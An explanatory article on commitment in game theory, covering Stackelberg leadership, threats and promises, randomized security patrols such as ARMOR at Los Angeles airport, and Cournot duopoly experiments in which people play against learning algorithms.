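# When a fixed, predictable policy beats an adaptive opponent through commitment

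## What commitment means and when it can pay

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each player's result depends on what the others do. In game theory, a commitment is a policy that a player fixes before the opponent chooses, in a way that the opponent can see and the player cannot undo. Players who adapt usually do better, because an opponent who learns can exploit someone who never changes course. Commitment is the main exception, because an opponent who sees that a player cannot adjust may have no better choice than to give way. The idea appears in the economics of competing firms, nuclear strategy, research on how species evolve together, the planning of airport patrols, and, more recently, research on AI agents that can read each other's code.

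John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, used commitment to help define rational play. As Leonardos and Melolidakis recount in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), they found this easiest to do by imagining that one player chooses openly and the other responds. The economist Thomas Schelling made commitment a subject in its own right. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Schelling later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, from reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book rather than the book itself.

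### The usual picture

If a rock-paper-scissors player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who notices can throw paper every round, winning half the rounds, drawing a quarter and losing a quarter. If a win adds one point and a loss subtracts one, the opponent gains a quarter of a point per round on average until the player changes strategy.

A policy is a complete rule for what a player does in every situation. The rock-lover's policy is a mixed strategy, a random choice with set probabilities, while a player who always throws paper is using a pure strategy. Paper is the best response to the rock-lover, meaning the choice that does best against the other player's policy. If the rock-lover notices and shifts towards scissors, paper stops being the best response and the opponent has to change too. Both players stop having a reason to change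 only when each throws every sign a third of the time. A pair of policies like this, each a best response to the other, is a Nash equilibrium.

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, which means that whatever one player gains, the other loses. In a general-sum game, both players can gain or lose together, as when two drivers avoid a crash or fail to. Nearly everything interesting about commitment happens in general-sum games.

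### Fixed, predictable and committed

The rock-lover is a fixed player, whose policy does not change in response to how the opponent plays. An adaptive player changes its policy based on what the opponent does or seems likely to do. Being fixed, being predictable and being committed are different properties, though they are easy to confuse.

A player who always chooses moves by rolling a die has a fixed policy, yet nobody can forecast the next move. An adaptive player can be entirely predictable. If it always gives a best response, anyone who knows its payoffs can work out its reply to any move. The leader binds itself because it can foresee how such a flexible opponent will respond.

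A fixed policy is also not necessarily a commitment. A house buyer who has privately resolved never to pay more than a certain price has a fixed policy, but the seller does not know it and will keep haggling, so the buyer is bound by the limit without benefiting from it. Schelling called binding oneself in this way a "needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it.

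A fixed policy can still react to the opponent. The rule "copy whatever the opponent did last" never changes, even though the moves it produces do. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) studies a player who commits to a whole learning algorithm, a function from the history of play to the next move. The opponent knows the algorithm and picks the sequence of moves that does best against it. The player learns from round to round, but the algorithm is fixed and the opponent responds to it. Whether a player counts as fixed or adaptive therefore depends partly on whether "policy" refers to the moves or to the rule that produces them.

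### The leader's value

The player who commits first is the leader, and the player who sees the commitment and responds to it is the follower. Write x for the leader's policy and y for the follower's, u_L(x, y) and u_F(x, y) for their payoffs, and BR(x) for the set of the follower's best responses to x, that is, the choices of y that make u_F(x, y) as large as possible. The leader's value is then

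V = max over x of [ max over y in BR(x) of u_L(x, y) ]

or in words, the most a leader can get by committing when the follower gives a best response. The inner maximum deals with ties. Where several responses are equally good for the follower, the formula assumes the one that the leader likes best. Another name for V is the Stackelberg value, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, the economist who analysed a firm that fixes its output before its rival.

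Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm gave a small example in *Computing the optimal strategy to commit to* (2006). The leader picks Up or Down and the follower picks Left or Right. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Suppose first that both players choose at the same time. Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does. Against Left, the leader gets 2 from Up instead of 1, and against Right, 4 instead of 3. The follower therefore expects Up and plays Left. Up and Left is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and it gives the leader 2 and the follower 1.

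If the leader commits to Down, the follower gets 0 from Left and 1 from Right, so the follower plays Right and the leader gets 3. No sensible player would choose Down in the simultaneous game, because it gives the leader less than Up in both columns. Committing to Down helps the leader only because it changes the follower's choice.

A mixed strategy does better still. Suppose the leader commits to playing Down with probability p and Up otherwise. The follower then expects 1 − p from Left and p from Right, so it is willing to play Right if p is at least one half. Against Right the leader earns 4(1 − p) + 3p = 4 − p, so it wants the smallest p at which the follower will still play Right. The leader's value is therefore 3.5, at p = 1/2. The follower is indifferent at that point, so the leader gets 3.5 only if the follower breaks the tie by playing Right. But a leader who plays Down 51 per cent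 of the time makes Right strictly better for the follower and still earns 3.49. The follower's expected payoff drops from 1 to about a half.

Conitzer's *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2016) analyzes the same game, with each of the leader's payoffs lowered by one, and describes two mistakes the leader can make. The first is to announce Down without being bound to it. Whatever the follower does, the leader gains a point by switching back to Up, so the follower ignores the announcement and plays Left. The second is to toss a coin and commit openly to the result. The follower then sees the result before moving, and the leader gets 2 after Up and 3 after Down, an average of 2.5. To earn 3.5, the leader needs a follower who knows the odds but doesn't see the result before moving.

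### Threats and promises

So far the leader has committed to an action, or to odds over actions, and carries it out whatever the follower does. A leader may instead commit to a response rule, which makes the leader's move depend on the follower's. A rule to punish an unwelcome move is a threat, and a rule to reward a welcome one is a promise. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, says both can serve either deterrence, which aims to stop someone acting, or compellence, which aims to make someone act.

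A leader can gain more by committing to a rule for responding to the follower than by any commitment to an action. In the game above, suppose the follower moves first, after the leader has committed to answer Left with Down, and Right with Up 99% of the time and Down 1% of the time. The follower would get 0 from Left and 0.01 on average from Right, so it plays Right, and the leader gets 3.99 on average.

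But when the time comes, the leader would rather break both halves of the rule. After Left, the leader would prefer Up, which yields 2, to the promised punishment, which yields 1. After Right, the leader would prefer to play Up every time. Schelling took this to be the distinctive feature of a threat of mutual harm: the threatener has an incentive to be bound to the threat but none to carry it out, either beforehand or afterwards. A threat or promise is credible when the other side has reason to believe that the player will carry it out. Slantchev groups the ways of making one credible into restricting one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs and manipulating risk.

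Committing to an action, making a threat and making a promise also differ in when the leader has to give something up. A leader committed to an action does so every time, as the leader here does by playing Down. A leader who makes a threat loses nothing if it works, because nobody has to carry it out, but may lose a great deal if it fails. A leader who makes a promise has to give something up when it works, because the promise must then be kept.

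### Why zero-sum games are different

A rock-paper-scissors player who commits to rock loses every round to paper. One who commits to throwing each sign a third of the time loses nothing, but gains nothing either, and the same holds for the best mixed commitment in every two-player zero-sum game. The reason is the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928. If u is the leader's payoff, then

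max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y)

where x and y range over mixed strategies. The left side is what a player can secure by choosing odds first and in the open. The follower's best response in a zero-sum game is by definition whatever hurts the leader most, hence the minimum. The right side is what the same player gets by moving second, with the opponent's odds in plain view. Since the two are equal, it makes no difference who goes first. With pure strategies the equality can fail badly: in rock-paper-scissors the first mover gets −1 and the second mover +1.

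Commitment helps the leader by inducing the follower to choose a response that the leader prefers. In a zero-sum game, any response that is better for the leader is worse for the follower by the same amount, so commitment cannot give the follower a reason to choose it.

Committing to a mixed strategy can be useless even outside zero-sum games. Leonardos and Melolidakis show that this is true of "weakly unilaterally competitive" games, where a player who gains by changing policy never helps the other by doing so. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is such a game. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The follower therefore defects whether the leader commits to cooperating or to defecting. (The leader could gain by committing instead to a response rule, "I will cooperate if and only if you have".) But Leonardos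 and Melolidakis also find that a leader can gain from commitment in several other families of games that theorists had proposed as close relatives of zero-sum games, so a strong element of conflict does not by itself rule out a gain.

### Can the power to commit do harm?

A badly chosen commitment can hurt the player who makes it, as committing to rock or any other pure strategy does in rock-paper-scissors. But in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that a leader who can commit to any mixed strategy does at least as well as in the simultaneous game.

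The comparison with simultaneous play assumes that there are two players with finitely many actions each, that the leader cannot change the probabilities it commits to, and that the follower sees those exact probabilities, but not the draw, and always gives a best response. If the game is also non-degenerate, the leader has a single equilibrium payoff from committing, which is at least as high as its payoff in every Nash or correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Non-degeneracy means that no mixed strategy has more pure best responses than the number of actions it mixes, which rules out certain coincidental ties. In a correlated equilibrium, a go-between draws a pair of actions at random and tells each player privately which one to take, and neither player has a reason to disobey.

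In degenerate games the result is weaker. The leader's possible payoffs then form an interval, and von Stengel and Zamir compare the whole interval with the range of payoffs in the simultaneous game. An extreme example shows why this is necessary. The leader has one action and the follower has two. The follower gets the same payoff from both, but the leader gets 0 from one and 1 from the other. Commitment changes nothing here, and the leader may end up with 0 even though the simultaneous game has an equilibrium in which the leader gets 1.

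Conitzer gives a short argument for the main case. If the leader commits to its own strategy from its favourite Nash equilibrium, every action the follower was mixing over is still a best response. At least one of those actions gives the leader no less than the average over all of them, which is its equilibrium payoff. The leader therefore loses nothing if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, or if the leader can shift its probabilities slightly to make that action the follower's only best response. It can then look for a better commitment.

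Conitzer and Dmytro Korzhyk observed in 2011 that finding the best commitment is the same mathematical problem as finding the leader's best correlated equilibrium, but without the constraints that require the leader to have no wish to deviate. Dropping constraints can never lower a maximum, so the leader does at least as well by committing as in its best correlated equilibrium. In the Up-Down game, the leader's whole gain comes from dropping these constraints, because they would prevent it from ever playing Down.

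When commitment lets a leader beat every Nash equilibrium, the leader usually has to randomize to get the full gain. Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that in a non-degenerate game, if the best commitment is a pure action, then that action and the follower's response already form a Nash equilibrium. In the game of chicken, for instance, a driver who throws away the steering wheel selects one of the game's existing equilibria. In the earlier example, committing to Down alone beats the Nash payoff but falls half a point short of the leader's value.

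Commitment by the leader need not hurt the follower. In the usual version of the Traveler's Dilemma, two travellers each claim between 2 and 100 for identical lost luggage. The airline pays both the lower sum, with a bonus of 2 for whoever named it and a penalty of 2 for the other. Each traveller wants to undercut the other by one, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 2. If one traveller commits to claiming 100, the other does best by claiming 99. The leader then receives 97 and the follower 101. Leonardos and Melolidakis calculated the best mixed commitment and found that it also gives both players equal payoffs near the top of the range. It is much closer than the Nash equilibrium to what people do in experiments.

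### Five conditions

So commitment should benefit the leader when the game is not zero-sum, the opponent sees the commitment, the leader cannot undo it, the opponent can still adapt and pursues its own payoff, and the opponent has not committed first. Each of these conditions except the first has a complication.

Researchers disagree about how accurately the opponent must observe the leader's move. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the follower's observation destroys the advantage of moving first. Suppose the follower's information in the Up-Down game is wrong one time in a hundred. A follower who is certain that the leader has played Down will treat any report of Up as an error and play Right anyway. The leader should then play Up and take 4. The only stable outcome in pure strategies is again Up and Left. *The Fragility of Commitment*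 finds a similar effect when checking the leader's move slightly lowers the follower's payoff. A follower who already knows what to expect will not check, so the leader has no reason to keep to the commitment.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. His game also has a mixed equilibrium which, when the noise is small, lies close to the outcome with perfect sight. Oechssler and Schlag (2001) replied by simulating neither side's reasoning and asking instead where learning and evolution might lead, and found that almost all the processes they considered admit the equilibrium without any advantage. The laboratory evidence is kinder to the leader. The experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tried four versions of a game like Bagwell's, with signals of differing quality,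 and experienced players did not behave as he predicted. *The Fragility of Commitment* likewise restores the value of commitment once players are less than fully rational. It seems fair to conclude that imperfect sight is a serious problem mainly against opponents who reason flawlessly and think they already know the answer.

Commitments are hard to make irrevocable. Schelling imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than the house is worth, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Schelling's remedy was to bet with so many people that nobody could afford to track them all down. Partial commitment carries a different risk. *The Limits of Commitment*,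 by Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, shows that a leader who can commit only to certain sets of actions ends up, under some arrangements, with less than the worst payoff available from moving simultaneously.

The fourth condition is that the opponent understands the commitment and responds in its own interest. Conitzer notes that against a player who always throws scissors, committing to equal odds in rock-paper-scissors gives up the easy wins that throwing rock would bring. Spite is more dangerous. If the follower in the Up-Down game resents a commitment to Down and plays Left, the leader gets 1, half its payoff in the simultaneous game. Schelling allowed for the same response in the house sale, where an enraged seller might refuse to sell. He also remarked that a threat of mutual destruction cannot deter an adversary too unintelligent to understand it.

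Finally, it matters who commits first. Schelling described a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. The first person to attach them to an offer wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. If people there bargain by letter, however, two binding offers may cross in the post, and then there is no sale even though both sides wanted one. Someone who cannot receive letters has an advantage if the other side knows it, because no incoming commitment can deter that person from making one. Waiting can also have advantages. In *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing* (1993), van Damme and Hurkens let players choose when to move. Each player can commit early and force the other to respond, or move late and give a best response. Committing early is usually better for someone who expects a threat. In Schelling's example, a police officer with numbered, unerasable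 tickets writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver, so the driver has nothing to gain by making threats.

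## Guard patrols whose odds are known to the attacker

In a security game, the defender has too few guards to cover every target. The defender, as leader, commits to a random patrol schedule, and the attacker, as follower, studies it before choosing where to strike. An attacker who watches for long enough can learn how often a guard stands at each target, but not where the guards will be on a given day. Airport police, air marshals and coast guards have planned patrols in this way since 2007.

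### Two terminals and one guard

Suppose an airport has two terminals, A and B, and one guard, who stops any attack at his terminal. In the zero-sum version, a successful attack gains the attacker 2 at A or 1 at B, and the defender loses the same amount. If the guard always stands at A, the attacker can hit B, and the defender loses 1. If the guard is at A with probability p, the attacker expects 2(1 − p) from attacking A and p from attacking B. The defender wants the larger of these to be as small as possible, which happens when they are equal, at p = 2/3. The defender then loses 2/3 on average wherever the attacker goes. By the minimax theorem, it makes no difference whether the attacker knows the odds.

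Now suppose that the attacker still gains 2 at A or 1 at B, but the defender loses 1 at A or 3 at B, perhaps because A is more famous and B more crowded. If both sides choose at the same time, the guard must again be at A two-thirds of the time, because no other odds leave the attacker indifferent between A and B. The attacker goes to A three-quarters of the time, which leaves the defender indifferent too. The defender loses an average of 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 when guarding A and 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 when guarding B.

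A defender who can commit does much better by guarding A slightly less. At 66 per cent, the attacker expects 0.68 from A and 0.66 from B, and so attacks A. The defender loses 1 on the 34 per cent of days when the guard is at B, and nothing otherwise. Raising the odds toward two-thirds brings the expected loss arbitrarily close to 1/3.

| General-sum version | Guard at A | Attack on A | Defender's average loss |
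|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at the same time | 66.7% | 75% | 0.75 |
| Defender commits to odds | 66% | 100% | 0.34 |
| Attacker sees where the guard is | 0% | 100% | 1 |

The patrol odds in the first two rows differ by less than a percentage point, yet the defender's loss falls by more than half. Nearly all of this reduction comes from steering the attacker away from B, where an attack would hurt the defender most. The attacker's expected gain also rises slightly, from 0.67 to 0.68.

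The day's draw must stay secret, as in the Up-Down game. If the attacker sees it, no mixture can beat the best fixed arrangement. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) makes this point about monitoring computer networks. Here the best fixed arrangement is to leave the guard at B, with a loss of 1, as the last row of the table shows.

The defender must also commit to the odds. Once the attacker is certain to choose A, the defender would prefer to guard A every day. So the defender can steer the attacker to A only if the attacker believes the guard will keep spending a third of his days at a terminal the attacker won't choose.

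### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

The first well-known system of this kind was ARMOR, which researchers at the University of Southern California built for the police at Los Angeles International Airport. The police used it to place checkpoints on the roads into the airport from August 2007, and to assign dog teams to the eight terminals from that November. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) reports that the police had previously alternated their checkpoints, a routine that an observer could learn.

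The police could not know what kind of attacker they faced, so the model included several types, each with its own payoffs and an estimated probability. A well-financed terrorist, for instance, could do more damage than an amateur. The payoffs also depended on the target and on the chance of catching someone in heavy traffic. The game was not zero-sum, partly because an attacker might value the publicity even if caught.

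With one type of attacker, such a game is fairly easy to solve. For each target, a computer finds the patrol odds that are best for the police among those that make the attacker choose that target, and then keeps the best result. With several types, each may choose a different target. Four types and eight terminals allow 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations of responses, and the number grows exponentially with the number of types. ARMOR's solver, DOBSS, avoids listing the combinations by treating each type separately within one optimization problem:

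maximize Σ p_l R^l_ij x_i q^l_j (summed over l, i and j)

subject to 0 ≤ a_l − Σ_i C^l_ij x_i ≤ (1 − q^l_j) M for every type l and target j

Here x_i is the probability of patrol plan i, p_l is the probability of attacker type l, and R and C are the payoffs to the police and the attacker. The variable q^l_j equals 1 if type l attacks target j and 0 otherwise, and each type picks exactly one target. The left-hand inequality makes a_l at least as large as the type's payoff from any target. M is a very large number, so the right-hand inequality matters only for the target the type attacks, where it forces the payoff to equal a_l. Each type therefore attacks a target that is best for it. Replacing each product x_i q^l_j with a single variable makes the problem linear apart from the 0-or-1 choices, so standard software can solve it. The largest game for the dog patrols had 784 police plans. DOBSS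 solved it for four attacker types within 80 seconds, while an older method failed to finish in 20 minutes with more than two types.

The program then used the optimal odds to draw a random schedule. Officers could require or forbid a checkpoint when they had special information, and the program warned them if a change departed sharply from the odds. Frequent changes would have replaced the calculated odds with the officers' own habits. Officers disliked the first schedules for dog patrols because they were too detailed, so the designers switched to looser ones.

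In simulations, three dog teams that chose terminals using ARMOR's odds did better than six teams that chose them with equal probability. For one Friday, the police scored 1.37 with the three teams and −1.47 with the six. But the simulations scored both schedules with the payoffs ARMOR was built to maximize, against attackers who responded as the model assumed. At the airport, the police praised the system and made several arrests at its checkpoints, mostly of people with weapons in their cars. Pita and colleagues acknowledged that this was not a controlled experiment.

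### If the attacker is not watching

An attacker may strike without knowing the odds, because surveillance takes resources and some guards work undercover. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) proved that in a large class of patrol games, the best odds to commit to are also equilibrium odds in the simultaneous game, where the attacker acts without seeing the odds. In these games, the defender can use the same odds whether or not the attacker has observed them.

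The result assumes that the attacker strikes only one target, that covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, and that a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any smaller part of that group. Under these conditions, every optimal commitment holds the attacker's best payoff to the lowest level the defender can achieve, and every strategy that does this is part of some Nash equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, the defender cannot pick the wrong one, because any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

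If the guards are also interchangeable and each covers one target, the defender's best odds are unique, except in certain borderline cases. The Los Angeles airport game and the two-terminal example both have this form. In the two-terminal example, the committed odds are exactly two-thirds if the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour, and just below two-thirds if the defender has to break it. The defender loses 0.75 with either set of odds against an attacker who doesn't watch the patrols and plays the equilibrium mix. The police therefore lose nothing by preparing for an attacker who watches, provided that one who doesn't watch plays an equilibrium strategy.

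Air marshals are different because they fly round trips and cannot cover just one leg. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which one guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker is interested only in 1 and 2, and the defender would much rather have an attack on 1. Guarding that pair more than half the time makes the attacker prefer 2. The defender therefore commits to spending half the time at 3 and 4, where no attack will come, and gets a payoff of 9.5. In the simultaneous game, the guard stays with the first pair, the attacker chooses 2, and the defender gets −2. A marshal could cover one leg of a trip and fly the other as an ordinary passenger, but the attacker would have to believe that the marshal would not intervene in a hijacking on the second of these.

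The equivalence can also fail when the attacker strikes several targets at once. Suppose an attack on one target would be a disaster, but a guard there would hardly reduce the damage. A defender who can commit to a policy guards that target anyway, to divert attacks elsewhere. In a simultaneous game, guarding it cannot influence the attacker, so the defender puts the guard where he can prevent more damage.

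To see how often the two solutions differ, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. With a single attack, the best commitment failed to be an equilibrium strategy in fewer than 6 per cent of games, even when guards had to cover fixed groups of targets. With two or three attacks, it failed much more often. For such cases they proposed a model in which the attacker observes the odds with some probability and otherwise acts without knowing them, but they left open what a defender should do in general.

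### Attackers who make mistakes

The two-terminal commitment depends on the attacker noticing a very small difference in payoff. When the guard is at A 66 per cent of the time, attacking B instead of A lowers the attacker's expected payoff by only 0.02 but raises the defender's expected loss from 0.34 to 1.98. If the attacker sees no real difference between the terminals and chooses by coin toss, the defender loses 1.16 on average, more than in the simultaneous game.

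This fragility is typical. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, proved that if the leader's payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the best commitment is almost certain to be either a pure action or an unstable mixture. At an unstable mixture, the follower has another, equally good response that is worse for the leader. Shifting the odds slightly, as von Stengel and Zamir suggested, solves the problem only if the follower never makes even a small mistake.

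One remedy is to plan for an attacker who may accept any target whose payoff is within a set margin of the best, and who will choose whichever of these hurts the defender most. If that margin is 0.2 in the two-terminal game, the defender should guard A just under 60 per cent of the time. This raises the defender's loss from about 0.33 to 0.4, still far below 0.75.

Another approach is to predict the mistakes. Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, describe models in which the probability of an attack on target t is proportional to

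exp(w_t c_t + a_t)

where c_t is the chance that a guard covers the target, a_t is its attractiveness and w_t is a negative number. More guarding makes an attack less likely, but even a poor target has some chance of attracting one. Researchers estimate w_t and a_t from data on past choices. This suits poaching, where attacks are frequent and poachers do not plan like the model's perfect strategist. Airport police have far fewer attacks to learn from. A defender can also learn an attacker's payoffs by trying different patrol odds and watching the responses, although an attacker who realizes this may disguise his preferences.

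### Later systems and field trials

ARMOR had several successors. In 2018 Sinha and colleagues reported that the US Federal Air Marshal Service had used a system called IRIS since 2009, and that the Coast Guard was using one called PROTECT in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports. Rangers had tested PAWS, a wildlife patrol planner, in Uganda and Malaysia, and had begun using it in operations. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) includes a poaching game in which an attack is worth 2,350 to the poacher, roughly the black-market price in dollars of two elephant tusks, but 22,966 to the defender. Poachers in the model also prefer targets near an escape route, which makes no difference to the defender's loss. As with the two terminals, the two sides rank the targets differently, so the defender may be able to steer attacks toward targets that matter less to it.

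Few field trials have tested these systems. *Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) compared two kinds of schedule for ticket inspectors on a Los Angeles train line over 21 weekdays. Officers with game-theoretic schedules caught an average of 15.5 fare evaders per half-hour. Officers who started from a uniformly random schedule and could adjust it as they saw fit caught 9.6. But the officers with game-theoretic schedules also checked more passengers, about 97 per half-hour compared with 61, so both groups caught about 16 per cent of the people they checked. The game-theoretic schedules put officers where there were more passengers. The trial was too short to show whether fare evaders would learn the odds and respond to them.

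Better evidence that opponents adapt comes from drink-driving checks in Rajasthan, India. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned some police stations to hold every checkpoint at the best local site, and others to rotate among the best three. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17 per cent and deaths by 25 per cent, while fixed ones had no significant effect. Police at the fixed sites caught fewer drunk drivers over time. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) likewise found that inspections for illegal fish sales in Chile worked less well on a predictable schedule, because vendors learned to evade them.

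However, the Rajasthan drivers had to discover the police strategy for themselves. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that, given what drivers believed at the start, the police needed a campaign of about 100 days to convince them that any road might be checked. They estimate that if drivers had known the plan from the beginning, the best campaign would have lasted only 20 days, with 90 per cent of checkpoints on the drivers' preferred road.

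Many security managers still avoid randomizing. Kantor and Roberts (2025), in *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues*, surveyed security directors at American stadiums and arenas. More than half thought it important to select some bags at random for an extra check, but only 17 per cent had experience doing so. Some feared they could not justify a random method if an attacker got through. Others used methods they wrongly thought were random. Choosing every tenth visitor, for example, allows an accomplice to count the queue and tell an armed partner when to step back. At one venue, a supervisor was supposed to switch on a red light in randomly chosen lanes, but usually went through the lanes in order.

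## A firm that fixes its output and rivals that adjust

A firm can commit by fixing its output before its rival chooses, for example by signing contracts to deliver a set amount. In 1838 Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed a duopoly, a market with two sellers, in which each firm decides how much to produce. In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed a version in which one firm decides first.

Suppose that both firms sell the same good at a price of 109 minus their total output, and that each unit costs 1 to make. A firm that makes q units while its rival makes r then earns

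profit = (108 − q − r) q

where the bracket is the margin on each unit. One more unit earns this margin, but it also lowers the price of everything else the firm sells. The two effects balance at

q = (108 − r)/2

so for every two units the rival adds, the firm does best to make one fewer. If the firms choose at the same time, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to make 36. The price is then 37, and each firm earns 36 × 36 = 1,296.

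If one firm commits to an output of q, the follower will make (108 − q)/2. That leaves a margin of 54 − q/2 per unit, so the leader earns q(54 − q/2). The leader's profit is largest at q = 54. The follower then makes 27, the price falls to 28, and the leader earns 54 × 27 = 1,458 while the follower earns 27 × 27 = 729.

| | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at the same time | 36 and 36 | 37 | 1,296 and 1,296 |
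| One leads, the other follows | 54 and 27 | 28 | 1,458 and 729 |
| Both keep output low by agreement | 27 and 27 | 55 | 1,458 and 1,458 |
| Both commit to 54 | 54 and 54 | 1 | 0 and 0 |

The follower cuts its output only to limit its losses. If it kept making 36 units while the leader made 54, the price would be 19 and the follower would earn 648. By making 27, it sells a quarter less, but its margin rises by half, from 18 to 27.

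The leader must also be unable to cut its output later. Once the follower has chosen 27, the leader would do best by cutting to about 40, which would earn it 1,640 instead of 1,458. But a follower that expected 40 would make 34, the leader would then prefer 37, and the same reasoning continues until both firms are back at 36.

Only one firm can lead. If both commit to 54, the price equals the cost of production and neither makes a profit. Van Damme and Hurkens (2004) recount in *Endogenous price leadership* that von Stackelberg doubted such a market would be stable, because both firms want to lead. In earlier work, van Damme and Hurkens had argued that committing early is riskier for the firm with higher costs, so the more efficient firm should end up as leader.

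### People against learning algorithms

A player facing an opponent that learns from the past may be able to lead without a binding commitment, by producing the same large output every time. *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008) tested this with the market just described. In the experiment, 681 people each played 40 rounds against a computer, and repeat visits added another 580 games. Fifty of the participants played for money in a laboratory in Bonn, and the others played online for a place on a high-score table.

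The participants knew that their opponent was a program following a fixed algorithm, but not which of these five it was:

- Best response: make the output that would have done best against the person's last output.
- Fictitious play: make the output that does best against the whole record of the person's outputs.
- Imitate the best: repeat the last output unless the person earned more with a different one, and in that case copy the person.
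- Reinforcement learning: choose at random, favouring outputs that have earned high profits and outputs close to them.
- Trial and error: change output by 4 units, continue in the same direction if profit rises, and turn back if it falls.

The researchers added random variation to all of these except reinforcement learning, which is random already.

People produced 47.95 units on average and the computers 34.39. Against the best-response algorithm, online players averaged 52 units and the computer 28, close to the leader's 54 and the follower's 27. One player chose 55 in all 40 rounds. The computer soon settled near 27, and the player finished 57th overall. The player could have switched at any time, but the algorithm used only the previous round, so repeating the same choice had the same effect as a commitment.

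Even so, most people did not profit from leading on their first attempt. Against best response, fictitious play, and trial and error, first-time players earned slightly less on average than the Nash equilibrium profit of 1,296. They did worse against the other two algorithms. One reason is that a large output earns less until the opponent reduces its own. Producing 54 units against 36, for example, earns only 972. Fictitious play was particularly slow to adjust, because each new round changed only a small part of the record it responded to. People who played again earned more than the Nash profit, on average, against both best response and fictitious play.

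Nine of the ten highest scores came against reinforcement learning and depended a good deal on luck. In the best game, the algorithm got stuck at an output of about 10 units. The player chose roughly the best response and earned an average of 2,117 per round. This fits the usual view that an adaptive player exploits one who fails to adjust, which in this case was the computer.

### A cycle that earned more than steady leadership

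In each round, the best-response algorithm chooses the output that would have earned it the most against the person's output in the previous round. A player who always produces 54 can expect to earn 1,458 per round against it. Dürsch and colleagues found that one participant earned more by repeating a cycle of 108, 70, 54 and 42.

| Person's output | Computer's output | Margin | Person's profit |
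|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −1 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 38 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 35 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 39 | 1,638 |

The participant floods the market once, and the loss is small because the price cannot fall below zero. The computer then produces nothing in the next round and takes two more rounds to recover. The participant averaged a profit of 1,520, and commented "tried to trick him" after an early game and "tricked him" after a later one. Burkhard Schipper, one of the experimenters, proved that a four-round cycle is the best plan against this algorithm. The best whole-number cycle is 108, 68, 54 and 41, which earns an average of 1,522.

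The cycle is also a fixed policy, and no harder to predict than 55 every round. It works only because the algorithm responds a round late. A follower who saw the pattern would produce nothing against 108, 19 against 70, 27 against 54 and 33 against 42. The cycle would then earn about 1,044 per round, less than the Nash profit, while a steady 54 would still earn 1,458. A constant output suits an opponent who can anticipate it, but a player who plans ahead can often do better by varying its output against an opponent who reacts only to past rounds. Later theorems about learning algorithms make this precise.

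### Why the imitator did not give way

Imitate-the-best was as adaptive as the other algorithms, yet people could not exploit it. Both firms sell at the same price, so whenever that price is above cost, the firm with the larger output earns more. If a person makes 54 units while the imitator makes 40, the imitator moves up to 54 in the next round and both earn nothing. The person can then become the follower by cutting output to 27, the best response to 54, and earn 729. The imitator now earns 1,458, so it stays at 54.

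The person also cannot get the imitator to reduce its output by producing less themselves. The imitator copies a smaller output only if that output earned more, which requires a price below cost. Total output must then be above 108, so the larger of the two outputs must be above 54. An imitator making 54 or less therefore never lowers its output, apart from random variation. About one in six repeat players tried starting with a low output against it, but they seldom gained much. People's average profits against the imitator were less than half of what they earned against best response, fictitious play, or trial and error, and even the best first-time players earned less than 1,296.

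In *Unbeatable imitation*, three of the same researchers, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012), worked out when a rule like this is safe. In a symmetric two-player game, an opponent can keep gaining on an imitator without limit only if the differences between the players' payoffs form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. There, an opponent who has just won with paper knows that the imitator will throw paper next, and can win again with scissors, then with rock, and so on. Cournot duopoly has no such cycle, because the firm with the larger output earns more whenever the price is above cost. The researchers also include price competition, bargaining and arms races among the games in which hardly any strategy can do much better than an imitator.

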